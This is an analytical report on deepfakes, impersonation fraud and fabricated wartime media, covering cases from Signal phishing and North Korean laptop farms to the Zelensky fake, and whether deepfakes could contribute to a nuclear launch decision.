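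The evidence that the callers used AI to simulate Crosetto's voice is weaker than the headlines suggest. Crosetto says they did, and newspapers in several countries reported the case as a voice-cloning fraud. But La Repubblica reported that investigators were giving little attention to the AI theory and thought the callers might have used software to disguise their voices. D'Alessandro could not establish whether the voice was recorded or altered live. A good mimic could also have fooled the man who paid, especially since Crosetto says the two were strangers and the man would have known his voice mainly from broadcasts.

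Fraudsters have since also used a politician's face. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise* (Beltran, 2026) describes a fake prime minister of Singapore who joined a Zoom call, thanked the target for his time and helped cheat him of US$3.8 million.

### Thousands of accounts taken with text messages

Such approaches can work without a convincing AI voice. Russian intelligence services have broken into thousands of individual messaging accounts with ordinary text messages, according to *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), by the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The targets included current and former US officials, military personnel, political figures and journalists, most of them on Signal.

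In the messages, the attackers posed as the app's automated support service. They warned of suspicious activity on the user's account and asked the user to follow a link or send back a code. Users who complied either lost the account or unknowingly linked the attacker's device to it, which let the attacker read their messages along with them. The attackers did not need to break Signal's encryption, and the agencies call phishing "one of the most unsophisticated, yet effective means of cyber compromise".

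*Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026) reported that the victims in Germany included Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, despite his experience as a vice-president of the country's foreign intelligence service. The campaign continued after public warnings. In June, the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) attributed it to officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and to others working for Russian military services. By then the messages also asked for the key to a user's backups, which opens old conversations as well as new ones.

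The evidence that plain text works better is weak, even though the Russian services compromised thousands of accounts and the false Rubio has no known success. Nobody has published how many messages the Russian services sent, so their success rate could be tiny. The Rubio impostor is known to have approached only about five people. If each had a 45% chance of being fooled, all five would still escape about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five failures therefore can't rule out a method that works almost half the time, and only two of the targets are known to have received a voicemail.

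The two campaigns also relied on different lies. A support service has no familiar voice, and users expect it to send automated text, so a voice clone would add nothing and might seem odd. The same message can also be sent to any user of the app with almost no extra effort. Someone impersonating Rubio has to convince a particular minister that Rubio is calling, and a cloned voice may help with that, as it apparently did at Arup and Fideuram.

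A stolen account is also more convincing than a new one with an official-looking name. The thief can write to the owner's friends and colleagues from an account they already know, perhaps in the middle of an old conversation, so checking that the sender is a saved contact won't expose the fraud. The FBI and CISA advise people to verify unexpected messages through a different means of communication. Voice cloning could make the impersonation more convincing still, because the thief could send a voice message if a suspicious friend asked for one.

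### Remote workers under stolen names

An impostor who wants access for months can apply for a job. North Korean IT workers have done this on a large scale, posing as US residents to get remote work and sending much of the pay to their government. In April 2026, an American court sentenced two of their US-based helpers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, to 108 and 92 months in prison. From about 2021 to October 2024, their group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

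The scheme needed helpers in the US because employers send new staff a laptop. The helpers received the laptops at their homes and connected them so that workers overseas could control them. To employers, each laptop appeared to be in the US with the person they had hired. Kejia Wang supervised at least five helpers, who together kept hundreds of computers. The two men also set up shell companies to make the workers look as if they belonged to legitimate American firms.

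Other people sold separate parts of the service. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, received a 60-month sentence for supplying stolen identities that workers used at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. Christina Chapman, sentenced in 2025, charged the workers $176,850 for looking after laptops and filling in identity forms, Fortune (2025) reported. Two more laptop hosts, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, each received an 18-month sentence in 2026 for separate schemes that together affected almost 70 companies, according to CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

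The Wangs' scheme brought in more than $5 million, but only roughly $50,000 from each company, less than many programmers earn in a year. The companies also lost at least $3 million to legal fees, network repairs and other damage. Unlike a payment fraudster, who needs to be believed for a few hours, these workers had to stay credible for as long as they wanted to be paid, which usually meant doing the job.

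A hired worker gets a company laptop, a valid login and whatever files the job requires. Workers in the Wangs' scheme gained access to employers' source code and other sensitive data. One overseas member of the group spent about ten weeks in early 2024 accessing the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen material included technical data covered by US arms export controls. The Justice Department says North Korean workers in other cases have used stolen data to extort money from employers.

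The department's account of the Wang case mentions stolen identities, laptops and shell companies, but no altered faces. A background check on a stolen identity tends to come back clean because the named person is a real person with a real history. Like looking up the lawyers' names in the New York fraud, the check doesn't show who is on the call. An interviewer with a reliable photograph of the named person could notice the mismatch on video, and an altered face would help the applicant hide it.

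Video interviews may not be enough to expose a fake applicant. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise deception, hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean worker using a stolen American identity. The worker had passed a background check and four video interviews, and the photograph on the application was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm when the new laptop began loading malware, and its staff cut the machine off the same day.

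AI can also help with the work itself. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean operators had used its Claude models to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the jobs they were hired for. Some seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without the model. This help may matter more than a fake face, because an interview lasts an hour and the employer sees the worker's code and messages every day. It also makes technical tests less likely to catch an unqualified impostor.

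In a statement released by the Justice Department, the FBI asked companies to vet remote workers more carefully. More paperwork would probably add little, since the Wangs' workers passed the existing checks at more than 100 companies. Meeting the new hire in person would help more, if the interviewer attends and hands over the laptop. Unlike mailing the laptop to a home address, this would show the employer that the person interviewed is in the country and matches the identity document.

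## Fake orders and fake events in wartime

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a video about a minute long appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. It is probably the best-known fake wartime order. Whoever made it had to reach a whole army, so Zelensky was certain to hear of it, whereas the fraudsters who imitated executives needed to convince only one employee without the real executive finding out.

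### Zelensky's false surrender

The hackers used the credibility of a real broadcaster by breaking into the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. They ran messages there, supposedly from Zelensky, that urged Ukrainians to stop fighting and said he had fled Kyiv. The video then spread through a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel and the Russian social network VK, according to the *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank. NPR (2022) reported that hackers also placed the video on a Ukrainian news website, but could not say who had made it.

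Ukraine had predicted almost exactly this kind of fake. On 2 March, its land forces asked Facebook readers to imagine seeing and hearing Zelensky announce a surrender on television. They said such a fake would be meant to spread panic and get troops to retreat (Euronews, 2022). Tech Policy Press' *Purported Deepfake of Ukrainian President Zelensky Aired on Television Station Website* (2022) describes the notice as an attempt to inoculate the public.

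Zelensky answered the same day with a video on his Instagram page, saying that only Russian soldiers should give up their arms. The channel confirmed the hack, and Meta removed the fake from its platforms.

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, told Fortune (2022) that the video failed because it was unconvincing and Zelensky could respond quickly. Zelensky's head was crudely placed on a pale, motionless body, and the voice did not sound like his. The message also clashed with what he was publicly doing. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2022) notes that he addressed the US Congress that day and met online with the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court.

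We can't tell from one case which of these mattered most. Ukrainians ridiculed the picture and sound, so poor quality alone might have made the fake fail. Better software has since removed that weakness, but an early warning, a quick reply and a president visibly at work would still help against a flawless fake.

The reply depended on Zelensky being able to reach the public. If he had been cut off for a few hours, his silence would have seemed to confirm that he had fled.

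The army's chain of command offered another protection. A surrender order would normally come through commanders, and an officer who saw the video could ask headquarters whether it was real. Headquarters would be an independent check, because the hackers controlled only the television channel's ticker and website. A fake order is more dangerous to troops who have lost contact with their commanders, because they can't check it this way.

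Zelensky's denial did not persuade everyone. DFRLab found commenters in Russia who thought he had posted the surrender video in desperation and then changed his mind. A viewer who trusts neither side sees two videos in which Zelensky appears to contradict himself, and the second does not prove that the first was fake.

A fake video of Vladimir Putin announcing Russia's surrender also appeared on 16 March, and Euronews found one version with more than 50,000 views. A deepfake the following year was more successful. According to *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, it led people to believe that Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full-scale mobilisation. This was more plausible than surrender, since Putin had already ordered a partial mobilisation in 2022.

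Sensity, which sells detectors, argues in *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain* that later fakes aimed at Ukrainian civilians were meant to wear down trust in the state and the army gradually, without causing panic. This claim is hard to confirm or rule out, because people in a long war have many genuine reasons to lose trust in their government.

### A false explosion and a brief fall in share prices

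Unlike the surrender video, which had a false sender, a picture that spread on Twitter on 22 May 2023 showed a false event. It showed black smoke beside a building, and the accounts posting it claimed there had been an explosion at or near the Pentagon. Experts thought AI had probably generated the picture, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023).

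The picture spread just after the US stock market opened. One widely followed account shared it at 10:06, and by 10:10 the market had fallen 0.26%, according to The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*. An AFP report carried by The New Arab said the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.29% from Friday's close for a few minutes. The fact-checking site Snopes says only that the picture "may have" caused the dip. Gold and US government bond prices briefly rose at the same time, according to an Associated Press report in the Dumas Clarion, as they tend to when investors are frightened. That makes coincidence less likely, though the market can fall 0.3% on an ordinary morning.

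Local authorities had debunked the report within 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact, another fact-checking site. They didn't need to analyse the picture for signs of AI, because the fire department and the Pentagon's police knew there had been no explosion and said so publicly. The picture also showed a different building, not the Pentagon.

In 2013, a hoax without any picture moved the market three times as far. A false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account said that an explosion at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500 fell 0.9%, wiping out $130 billion in value within seconds, according to figures cited in *FaNDS* (2020), a paper on detecting fake news. The comparison is rough because the two hoaxes were ten years apart, but a trusted source may matter more than a convincing image to traders who act in seconds. The attackers in the Ukraine 24 hack also took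 over a news outlet.

The Pentagon picture was also easy to disprove because it showed a well-known place in a peaceful city. After a false report of a strike on a remote border post, it could take hours for anyone trustworthy to get there and look, and the other side would have no reason to help.

### India, Pakistan and later fighting

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and fakes circulated while the two governments made conflicting claims about aircraft losses. In the best-documented deepfake, Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit that his country had lost two jets. The investigative group Bellingcat traced the footage to a genuine 2024 press conference, to which someone had added false speech. The clip had nearly 700,000 views on X before a correction appeared beneath it, and several Indian news outlets reported the admission as real.

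The clip could be less convincing than a fake surrender and still be believed, because losing two jets was an ordinary event in that week's fighting and a military spokesman is the person who would announce it. Indian editors who wanted to check would have had to rely on Pakistan's denial, which they had reason to expect whether or not the jets were lost. Much of the other false material needed no AI. People passed off old footage and video game clips as scenes from the fighting.

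A few days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had praised Pakistan's air force as the undisputed king of the skies. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* found that no such article existed. The source was a fabricated picture of a front page, full of misspellings and apparently made with AI. Dar's foreign ministry or its embassy in London could have checked it in minutes. The mistake did little harm beyond embarrassing him, because he was making a speech and not giving an order, but it shows that a minister can accept a crude fake when it flatters his own side.

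During the 2026 Iran war, accounts that supported Iran's government posted AI-made propaganda that quickly went viral on X. Other false posts came from people hoping to earn money from the views. A sudden wave of fakes about an attack in a crisis therefore does not necessarily mean that an enemy government is behind it.

### The NATO planners who believed a news video

In late 2025, the American company Reality Defender took part in a NATO experiment on how AI-made content affects operational planners, the officers who turn political and military goals into campaign plans. Rauschenbach writes in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* that the planners were experienced and worked under time pressure. They received trustworthy analytical tools and detailed, verified reports that indicated no imminent threat. They also received misleading AI analysis and deepfakes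 designed by the company, including a fabricated news video. According to Rauschenbach, the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of the video and ordered military action in a fictional region.

The company sells detectors, and Rauschenbach runs its public-sector business. The company made the fakes, published the result and concluded that armed forces urgently need automated detection at every level of command. Its commercial interest is a reason to want NATO's account too, though the company's may be accurate.

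NATO's own published accounts give much less detail. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) mentions an experiment called "Cognitive Impact of Artificial Intelligence", held in Portugal that September. Three companies, one of them American, and eight supporting experts examined how AI influences the decisions of operators and commanders. This is probably the same line of work, but NATO named no company and gave no results. Its account of the final event in Istanbul, *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025), covers drones, mines and encryption but doesn't mention deepfakes. The same is true of *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025), from NCIA, the alliance's communications agency. NATO evidently takes the subject seriously, because it made cognitive warfare, its term for attacks on how people think and decide, a focus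 of the 2026 series.

Reality Defender's account leaves out how many planners took part, how many believed the video, what action they ordered and whether there was a comparison group. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the planners would have given the same order after reading the same false news as plain text, or after no false news at all. Officers in an exercise also expect something to happen and know that an attack on an imaginary region won't kill anyone, so they may believe false news and act on it more readily than they would in a real war.

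It is also unclear whether ignoring the reports was foolish. Suppose a verified report at 9:00 finds no threat on a border, and at 9:40 a news channel shows shells landing on a border town. The planners may reasonably think the situation has changed since the report. Their mistake would then be acting on one source without asking for a new report. The account also omits whether they could have asked for one.

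Retellings have made the result sound firmer. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* states that the planners' task was to tell good AI from bad AI, and that they were no better at detecting deepfakes than anyone else. The company's post contains neither claim. The difference matters because officers who miss fakes after being told to look for them give stronger evidence of poor detection than officers taken by surprise.

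Even if the company's account is accurate, it only partly supports the company's remedy. The planners already had correct information and did not use it, so under the same pressure they might also ignore a detector's warning. A rule requiring a second source to confirm the event before anyone orders an attack because of a news video would address the mistake directly. It would also work against a real video with a false caption. A useful follow-up would randomly assign planners to see the false news as video, as text or not at all, and then test the detector and the rule separately.

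### Sudan: when genuine recordings are called fake

A politician caught on tape can now say that AI made the recording. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as a deepfake. The excuse becomes more believable as deepfakes become better known.

Sudan's civil war between the army and a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) began in April 2023 and has produced both true and false claims about AI. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) sorted the most-liked replies to posts on X by whether the repliers trusted the post's claim.

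In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol responded to a leaked recording of him and others discussing the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. He posted a statement saying that AI had made the recording, but investigations found that it was authentic. Of 105 replies to his statement, 91.4% rejected it and two (1.9%) accepted it. Many of those who replied argued that AI could not have produced the inside jokes, the local slang and the voices talking over one another. That argument gets weaker as voice cloning improves.

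In the other post, from March 2024, the broadcaster Jonny Gould shared a recording in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians and tell soldiers to occupy homes. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports found that AI had generated it. This fake order was aimed at the public, presumably to make the general look like a war criminal. Of 106 replies, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post.

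The reasons for this distrust suggest that few people detected the fake. Mohamed gave each of the 87 distrustful replies up to three labels, and the published percentages fit a total of 146 labels. If that total is right, only about 15 replies called the recording fabricated. About 24 disputed what Gould wrote about the recording but not the recording itself, and some of these defended the order. One argued that the buildings stood near military sites, so the army might as well use them. The most common reason was distrust of Gould. People who reject a fake because they dislike the person sharing it may well believe the next one if a friend posts it.

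In a broader campaign early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that the RSF's leader, known as Hemedti, was dead and that every later sign of life was fake. Explanations for his appearances included AI, a twin and a humanoid robot. Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour, and 47.4% either distrusted the video or were unsure about it. The survey doesn't show how many of them blamed AI.

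Ardol's claim failed almost completely, while the claim about Hemedti left nearly half of the viewers doubtful. Mohamed attributes this difference to motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion. Believing Ardol would have meant excusing an unpopular politician, while for many Sudanese Hemedti's death would have meant that a hated commander had been punished or that the war might soon end. Ardol used the rumour about Hemedti in his own defence, writing that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, including a dead person's.

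The two percentages are not directly comparable, since one comes from replies on X and the other from a survey. Mohamed also warns that people who reply tend to be more political than people who only read. A false denial can also help a politician without convincing many strangers. It may be enough to give allies something to repeat or to delay an inquiry by a month.

Experiments by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, run on more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022, suggest that politicians can win back some support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation. This worked when the scandal appeared in a written report, but mostly failed when there was a video. Convincing fake video was much rarer then, so these false claims may work better against real video today.

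### Official decisions and public opinion

In these real cases, no military commander is known to have used force, held back or surrendered because of a deepfake. The only attack anyone reportedly ordered was on a place that does not exist. Officials mostly issued denials. The people shown to have acted on a fake were editors, social media users and probably some traders.

The difference makes sense because a general has subordinates to call and sensors to consult, while a member of the public may have only the clip. But armed forces, like the ministers contacted by the Marco Rubio impersonator, have little reason to admit a mistake, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that commanders are hard to fool. In August 2026, an American special operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future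 operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

Public opinion can also put pressure on officials who were never deceived. If millions of people believe that the enemy has admitted losing two jets, a government that knows the claim is false may still find it harder to accept a ceasefire. FDD (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, describes a NATO exercise that included this kind of pressure. Ukrainian specialists playing the enemy used AI-made social media campaigns to undermine confidence in the government while also causing power cuts, floods and a banking failure. The NATO teams successfully defended critical infrastructure in two of three scenarios. Because the attacks came together, the result doesn't show how much the AI-made posts contributed.

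The time available for a decision probably matters more than the decision-maker's rank. Authorities needed up to 20 minutes to refute the Pentagon picture, and Zelensky replied within the day. A cabinet that debates overnight can wait for such answers, but an air-defence officer with a few minutes to respond cannot, nor can a leader who has just been warned of a nuclear attack.

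## Could a deepfake help start a nuclear war?

Nobody has reported a deepfake setting off a nuclear alert or a launch. To judge the risk, we have to trace the steps from warning to launch, look for places where a fake could get in, and examine how people handled false alarms before deepfakes existed. The United States has published a good deal about its NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), the systems and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders, but its codes and alert plans are secret. Other nuclear powers have different arrangements, so what holds for the American system may not hold elsewhere.

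### From a warning to a launch

The first sign of a missile attack would probably come from satellites that detect the heat of a launch. Radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere would then search for the missiles in flight. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a requirement that warnings rest on several independent sources. If sunlight fooled a heat sensor, for example, radar would not repeat the error.

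Officers discuss the data in a series of secure conferences. In the first, they assess the warning. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, participants work out a response in a missile attack conference, then oversee the sending of orders in a final conference. The conferences link the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders, and each follows a script so that nobody skips a step.

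Only the president can order a launch, and the law does not require anyone else's agreement. He proves his identity with codes on a card known as the "biscuit", which he keeps on him or close by, and chooses from a set of prepared options. The codes do not verify that an attack is under way.

The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, then turn the order into a short encrypted message and send it over several separate communication systems. Crews check the message against sealed codes they received in advance to confirm that the order came from the proper authority.

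At that point the two-person rule requires two authorised operators to each confirm the order and act on it. The procedures divide critical information so that neither can complete the task alone. This protects against one operator who is disloyal, confused or deceived. But both operators check the same message and neither has the job of reassessing the radar data, so they will correctly confirm a real order that the president has given for a bad reason.

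A cloned voice alone should not pass as a launch order. A caller who sounded exactly like the president would still lack the president's codes, and missile crews act on coded messages, not voices. An impostor who had obtained the codes and access to the secure network would gain little from also cloning the voice.

The weaker point is what the president believes before giving the order. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes a speech by General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, describing part of the purpose of NC3 as "know when to shoot, know that that order was authentic". Codes can show whether an order is authentic, but knowing when to shoot depends on sensors, intelligence and people's judgement of both. A genuine order can therefore be based on a false belief, as with the payments at Fideuram.

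### Dumbacher's argument

In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that deceiving an American president for even a few minutes could be disastrous. The president can order a first or retaliatory strike without consulting anybody, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. The United States and Russia are also prepared to "launch on warning", firing after they detect incoming missiles but before any have landed.

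A deepfake could reach the president directly or through his staff. Dumbacher points out that Donald Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. When the warning system detects a threat, officials try to verify it with public sources as well as secret ones, and they may look at foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news reports. The evidence they use to check the warning could therefore include a fabricated speech.

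In her most believable scenarios, a deepfake gives a false explanation for a real event that sensors have detected. After watching it, a president might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an assault on an American ally.

Dumbacher also worries that AI inside the warning system could report a nonexistent attack to advisers who are inclined to trust it. People tend to over-trust machines. Participants at a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) noted research in which people followed a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to.

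For deepfakes, AI outside the warning system may matter more than AI inside it. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, warned of faked crisis statements by political or military leaders (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). He added that decision-makers may not know that AI in ordinary intelligence systems has shaped what they are reading. If an AI tool includes a faked speech in its summary of the overnight news, the summary will simply say that the speech took place, without the odd lip movements or unknown account that might have made a human viewer suspicious. By September 2026, Shanahan thought the most serious AI risks might lie more in its influence on what commanders believe than in direct control of weapons (Shanahan 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*).

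Dumbacher's real examples, such as the fake Zelensky surrender, did not involve a nuclear decision. A closer precedent did not involve AI. In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which an Israeli defence minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, apparently believed it and responded with a public nuclear threat, writing on Twitter that Israel had forgotten Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious. Nobody has reported that Asif's tweet changed the alert level of any weapons.

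### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. Less than five minutes after the alarm began, he told them it was false.

Petrov later gave several reasons. He had learned to expect an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Operators watching for visual signs of a launch saw none, and the ground radars had found nothing, although missiles that far away would still have been below their horizon. He was not certain, and told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he knew nothing had happened. Investigators traced the alarm to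 sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

The episode supports Dumbacher's case for keeping trained people in the warning system, because Petrov doubted a high-confidence computer alarm and had good reasons to. It is weaker evidence that one more error would have meant war, because Petrov could not launch anything himself. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, has also argued that Soviet leaders would have needed more than a satellite alarm to retaliate.

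It also shows where a deepfake might do harm. Petrov's first reason was a belief about how the United States would start a war. Relations were already bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and a convincing video of Ronald Reagan announcing a small "demonstration" strike would have undermined that belief. But the video would not have made the satellites more trustworthy, and the operators still would not have seen a missile.

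### The Hawaii alert of 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. According to the Federal Communications Commission's investigation, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill a few minutes earlier. The supervisor pretended to be calling from US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region, and played a recorded warning.

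The recording included the word "exercise" several times, but it also included the statement that this was not a drill, which departed from the agency's script. One officer took it for a real warning and sent the alert to the public. Colleagues who heard the same recording understood that it was an exercise.

An ordinary recording with no cloned voice, played over the phone in the name of a military headquarters, caused an official to send a false missile alert to all of Hawaii. The agency's software let one person send the alert, and the official did not have to call Pacific Command back first. Checking with the colleague at the next desk might have prevented the mistake, since that colleague had probably noticed the word "exercise" in the recording. Hawaii later required two people to send an alert.

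The military's own warning system never reported a missile. State officials confirmed this with Pacific Command about three minutes after the alert. The public waited 38 minutes for a correction on their phones, partly because the agency had no message ready for cancelling a false alarm.

This outcome supports Dumbacher's critics. The false warning deceived one official and then a large part of the public, but it did not deceive the people with radar and satellite data. Her argument still has some force, because for those three minutes the warning appeared to come from the state government. A leader elsewhere who saw it on a phone would have seen a genuine official message containing false information.

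### Why a video can't easily imitate an attack

The main reason to doubt the danger is that a missile attack leaves physical traces that a video cannot produce. Someone can fabricate footage of a launch in an afternoon, but satellites that detect a missile's heat and the early-warning radar in Greenland would not register anything. The same applies to a faked nuclear explosion, because sensors carried mainly on GPS satellites are designed to detect real ones. Warning-centre staff also deal with false and ambiguous signals throughout their careers, so they are harder to fool than the finance employees and businesspeople whom fraudsters have deceived.

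Officers in the American warning system have caught false data on their own screens. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live system and officers saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack. They checked the independent satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and concluded within about six minutes that the attack wasn't real. Hays notes that the first conference about the alarm never became a missile attack conference. Fighters still took off before the alarm was over.

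AI could also strengthen this protection. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says software might compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or recognise that a strange reading comes from a faulty sensor. A report on emerging technology and nuclear security (NTI, 2025) lists improved confidence in warnings as an opportunity and AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security as a risk.

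False context can still change how people read a true or ambiguous signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a satellite signal is 100 times more likely during an attack than at other times. On a quiet day, officers might put the chance of an attack in that hour at one in a million, and the signal would raise it to about 1 in 10,000. If they had just watched a rival leader apparently declare war, they might start from 1 in 1,000, and the same signal would raise the chance to about 1 in 11. If they then checked a radar that misses only 1 in 100 real attacks and it showed nothing, the chance would drop back to about 1 in 1,000.

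So a second sensor can undo most of the damage in this example if the officers wait until the missiles should be visible to it. If the sensors are working and the leader listens to the people who read them, it is therefore hard to believe Dumbacher's idea that a deepfake could convince a leader that a nuclear first strike had begun.

The protection is weaker in crises that don't start with missiles. A president could decide to strike first without a satellite warning, because he believes the enemy is about to attack or has done something unforgivable. Dumbacher mentions a false report of a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. A dirty bomb would not produce the signature of a nuclear explosion, so officials would depend on local witnesses, radiation readings and early news reports. A fake could also contribute to a conventional war that later becomes nuclear,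 though many separate decisions would come in between.

Countries with fewer sensors and closer enemies have less protection. A missile can travel between India and Pakistan in a few minutes. Saltini and colleagues note that both countries concentrate their command centres near the seat of government, which raises concern about single points of failure. People in those centres may have to judge a frightening video before they can check it against a second sensor.

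### The minutes available

Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for some missiles fired from submarines or from nearby. Only part of that time is available for a decision. If the warning comes 25 minutes before impact, assessing it takes 5 minutes, and sending the order and launching the missiles takes 10, then 10 minutes remain to reach the president, explain the situation and get a decision. With a 15-minute warning, there would be no time for those steps.

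These times look short beside the checks in past cases:

| False alarm | What ended the doubt | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| Training scenario on American screens, 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no attack | About 6 minutes |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | Petrov's judgement, then the absence of any missiles | Under 5 minutes to judge, 23 to be sure |
| Hawaii alert, 2018 | Pacific Command reported no launch | About 3 minutes for officials, 38 for the public |
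| Picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, 2023 | Local authorities said there had been none | Up to 20 minutes |

People with direct access to sensors needed about three to six minutes to reach a conclusion, less than the 10 minutes in the example. Local authorities took up to 20 minutes to check a picture from an ordinary city. A fake that sends officials looking for witnesses may therefore delay them longer than a false claim about missiles, which radar can test.

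Fakes can also waste time without convincing anyone. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. If five conflicting videos appear and staff need two minutes to dismiss each one, dismissing them all uses up the 10 minutes.

The deadline applies only if the president wants to launch before the enemy's missiles land. Dumbacher notes that current American policy also allows the president to wait. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate afterwards, so a false belief that lasts half an hour need not start a nuclear war if the president waits.

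### Buying more time

Dumbacher suggests requiring a waiting period in which intelligence staff validate the information behind a nuclear decision. She argues that accuracy should come before speed because the United States can still strike back after an attack.

If the attack is real, a country that waits could lose some of its land-based missiles, its communications or its president. A public commitment to wait would also end the deliberate ambiguity in US plans, which Hays explains is meant to keep any enemy from counting on destroying the missiles before they launch. For a large power with submarines, the delay still seems worth the risk, since a mistaken launch would probably start the war that the weapons exist to deter. The same rule would be much riskier for a smaller nuclear power that could lose most of its weapons in the first attack.

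She also suggests that future presidents might have to confer with congressional leaders before a first strike. That could stop a president who wants to attack because of a video on a phone, though the congressional leaders might have seen the same video. It wouldn't help with a false warning of incoming missiles, because the proposal doesn't cover retaliation. It would also make a planned strike harder to keep secret.

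Hays expects that well-designed AI could also make warning data clearer and leave more time for discussion. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that faster analysis would instead encourage leaders to decide faster. They also pointed out that governments can gain decision time without AI. A change in launch policy, for instance, could add more minutes than any software. The participants added that the United States had no agreed way to compare the options.

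### Asking the other government

A hotline is the most direct way to check whether a leader's speech was faked. If a video shows Xi Jinping declaring war, Washington can use a line that whoever posted the video doesn't control to ask Beijing whether he said it. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, has always carried text rather than speech, so a voice clone wouldn't help someone misuse it.

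Dumbacher's 2025 claim that Washington and Beijing had no such line needs qualifying. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but made limited use of it. Her underlying complaint still seems fair, because experts cited in Kommersant's *SCMP* say that existing arrangements can deal with an accidental collision at sea or in the air but not with a nuclear crisis.

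In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to prepare a memorandum on military crisis communication, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By mid-November, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much the memorandum should cover, Kommersant reported. At a summit with Trump and Vladimir Putin later that month, Xi proposed a crisis channel among all three powers. The leaders promised further talks on nuclear risks but announced no concrete arms control agreement, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

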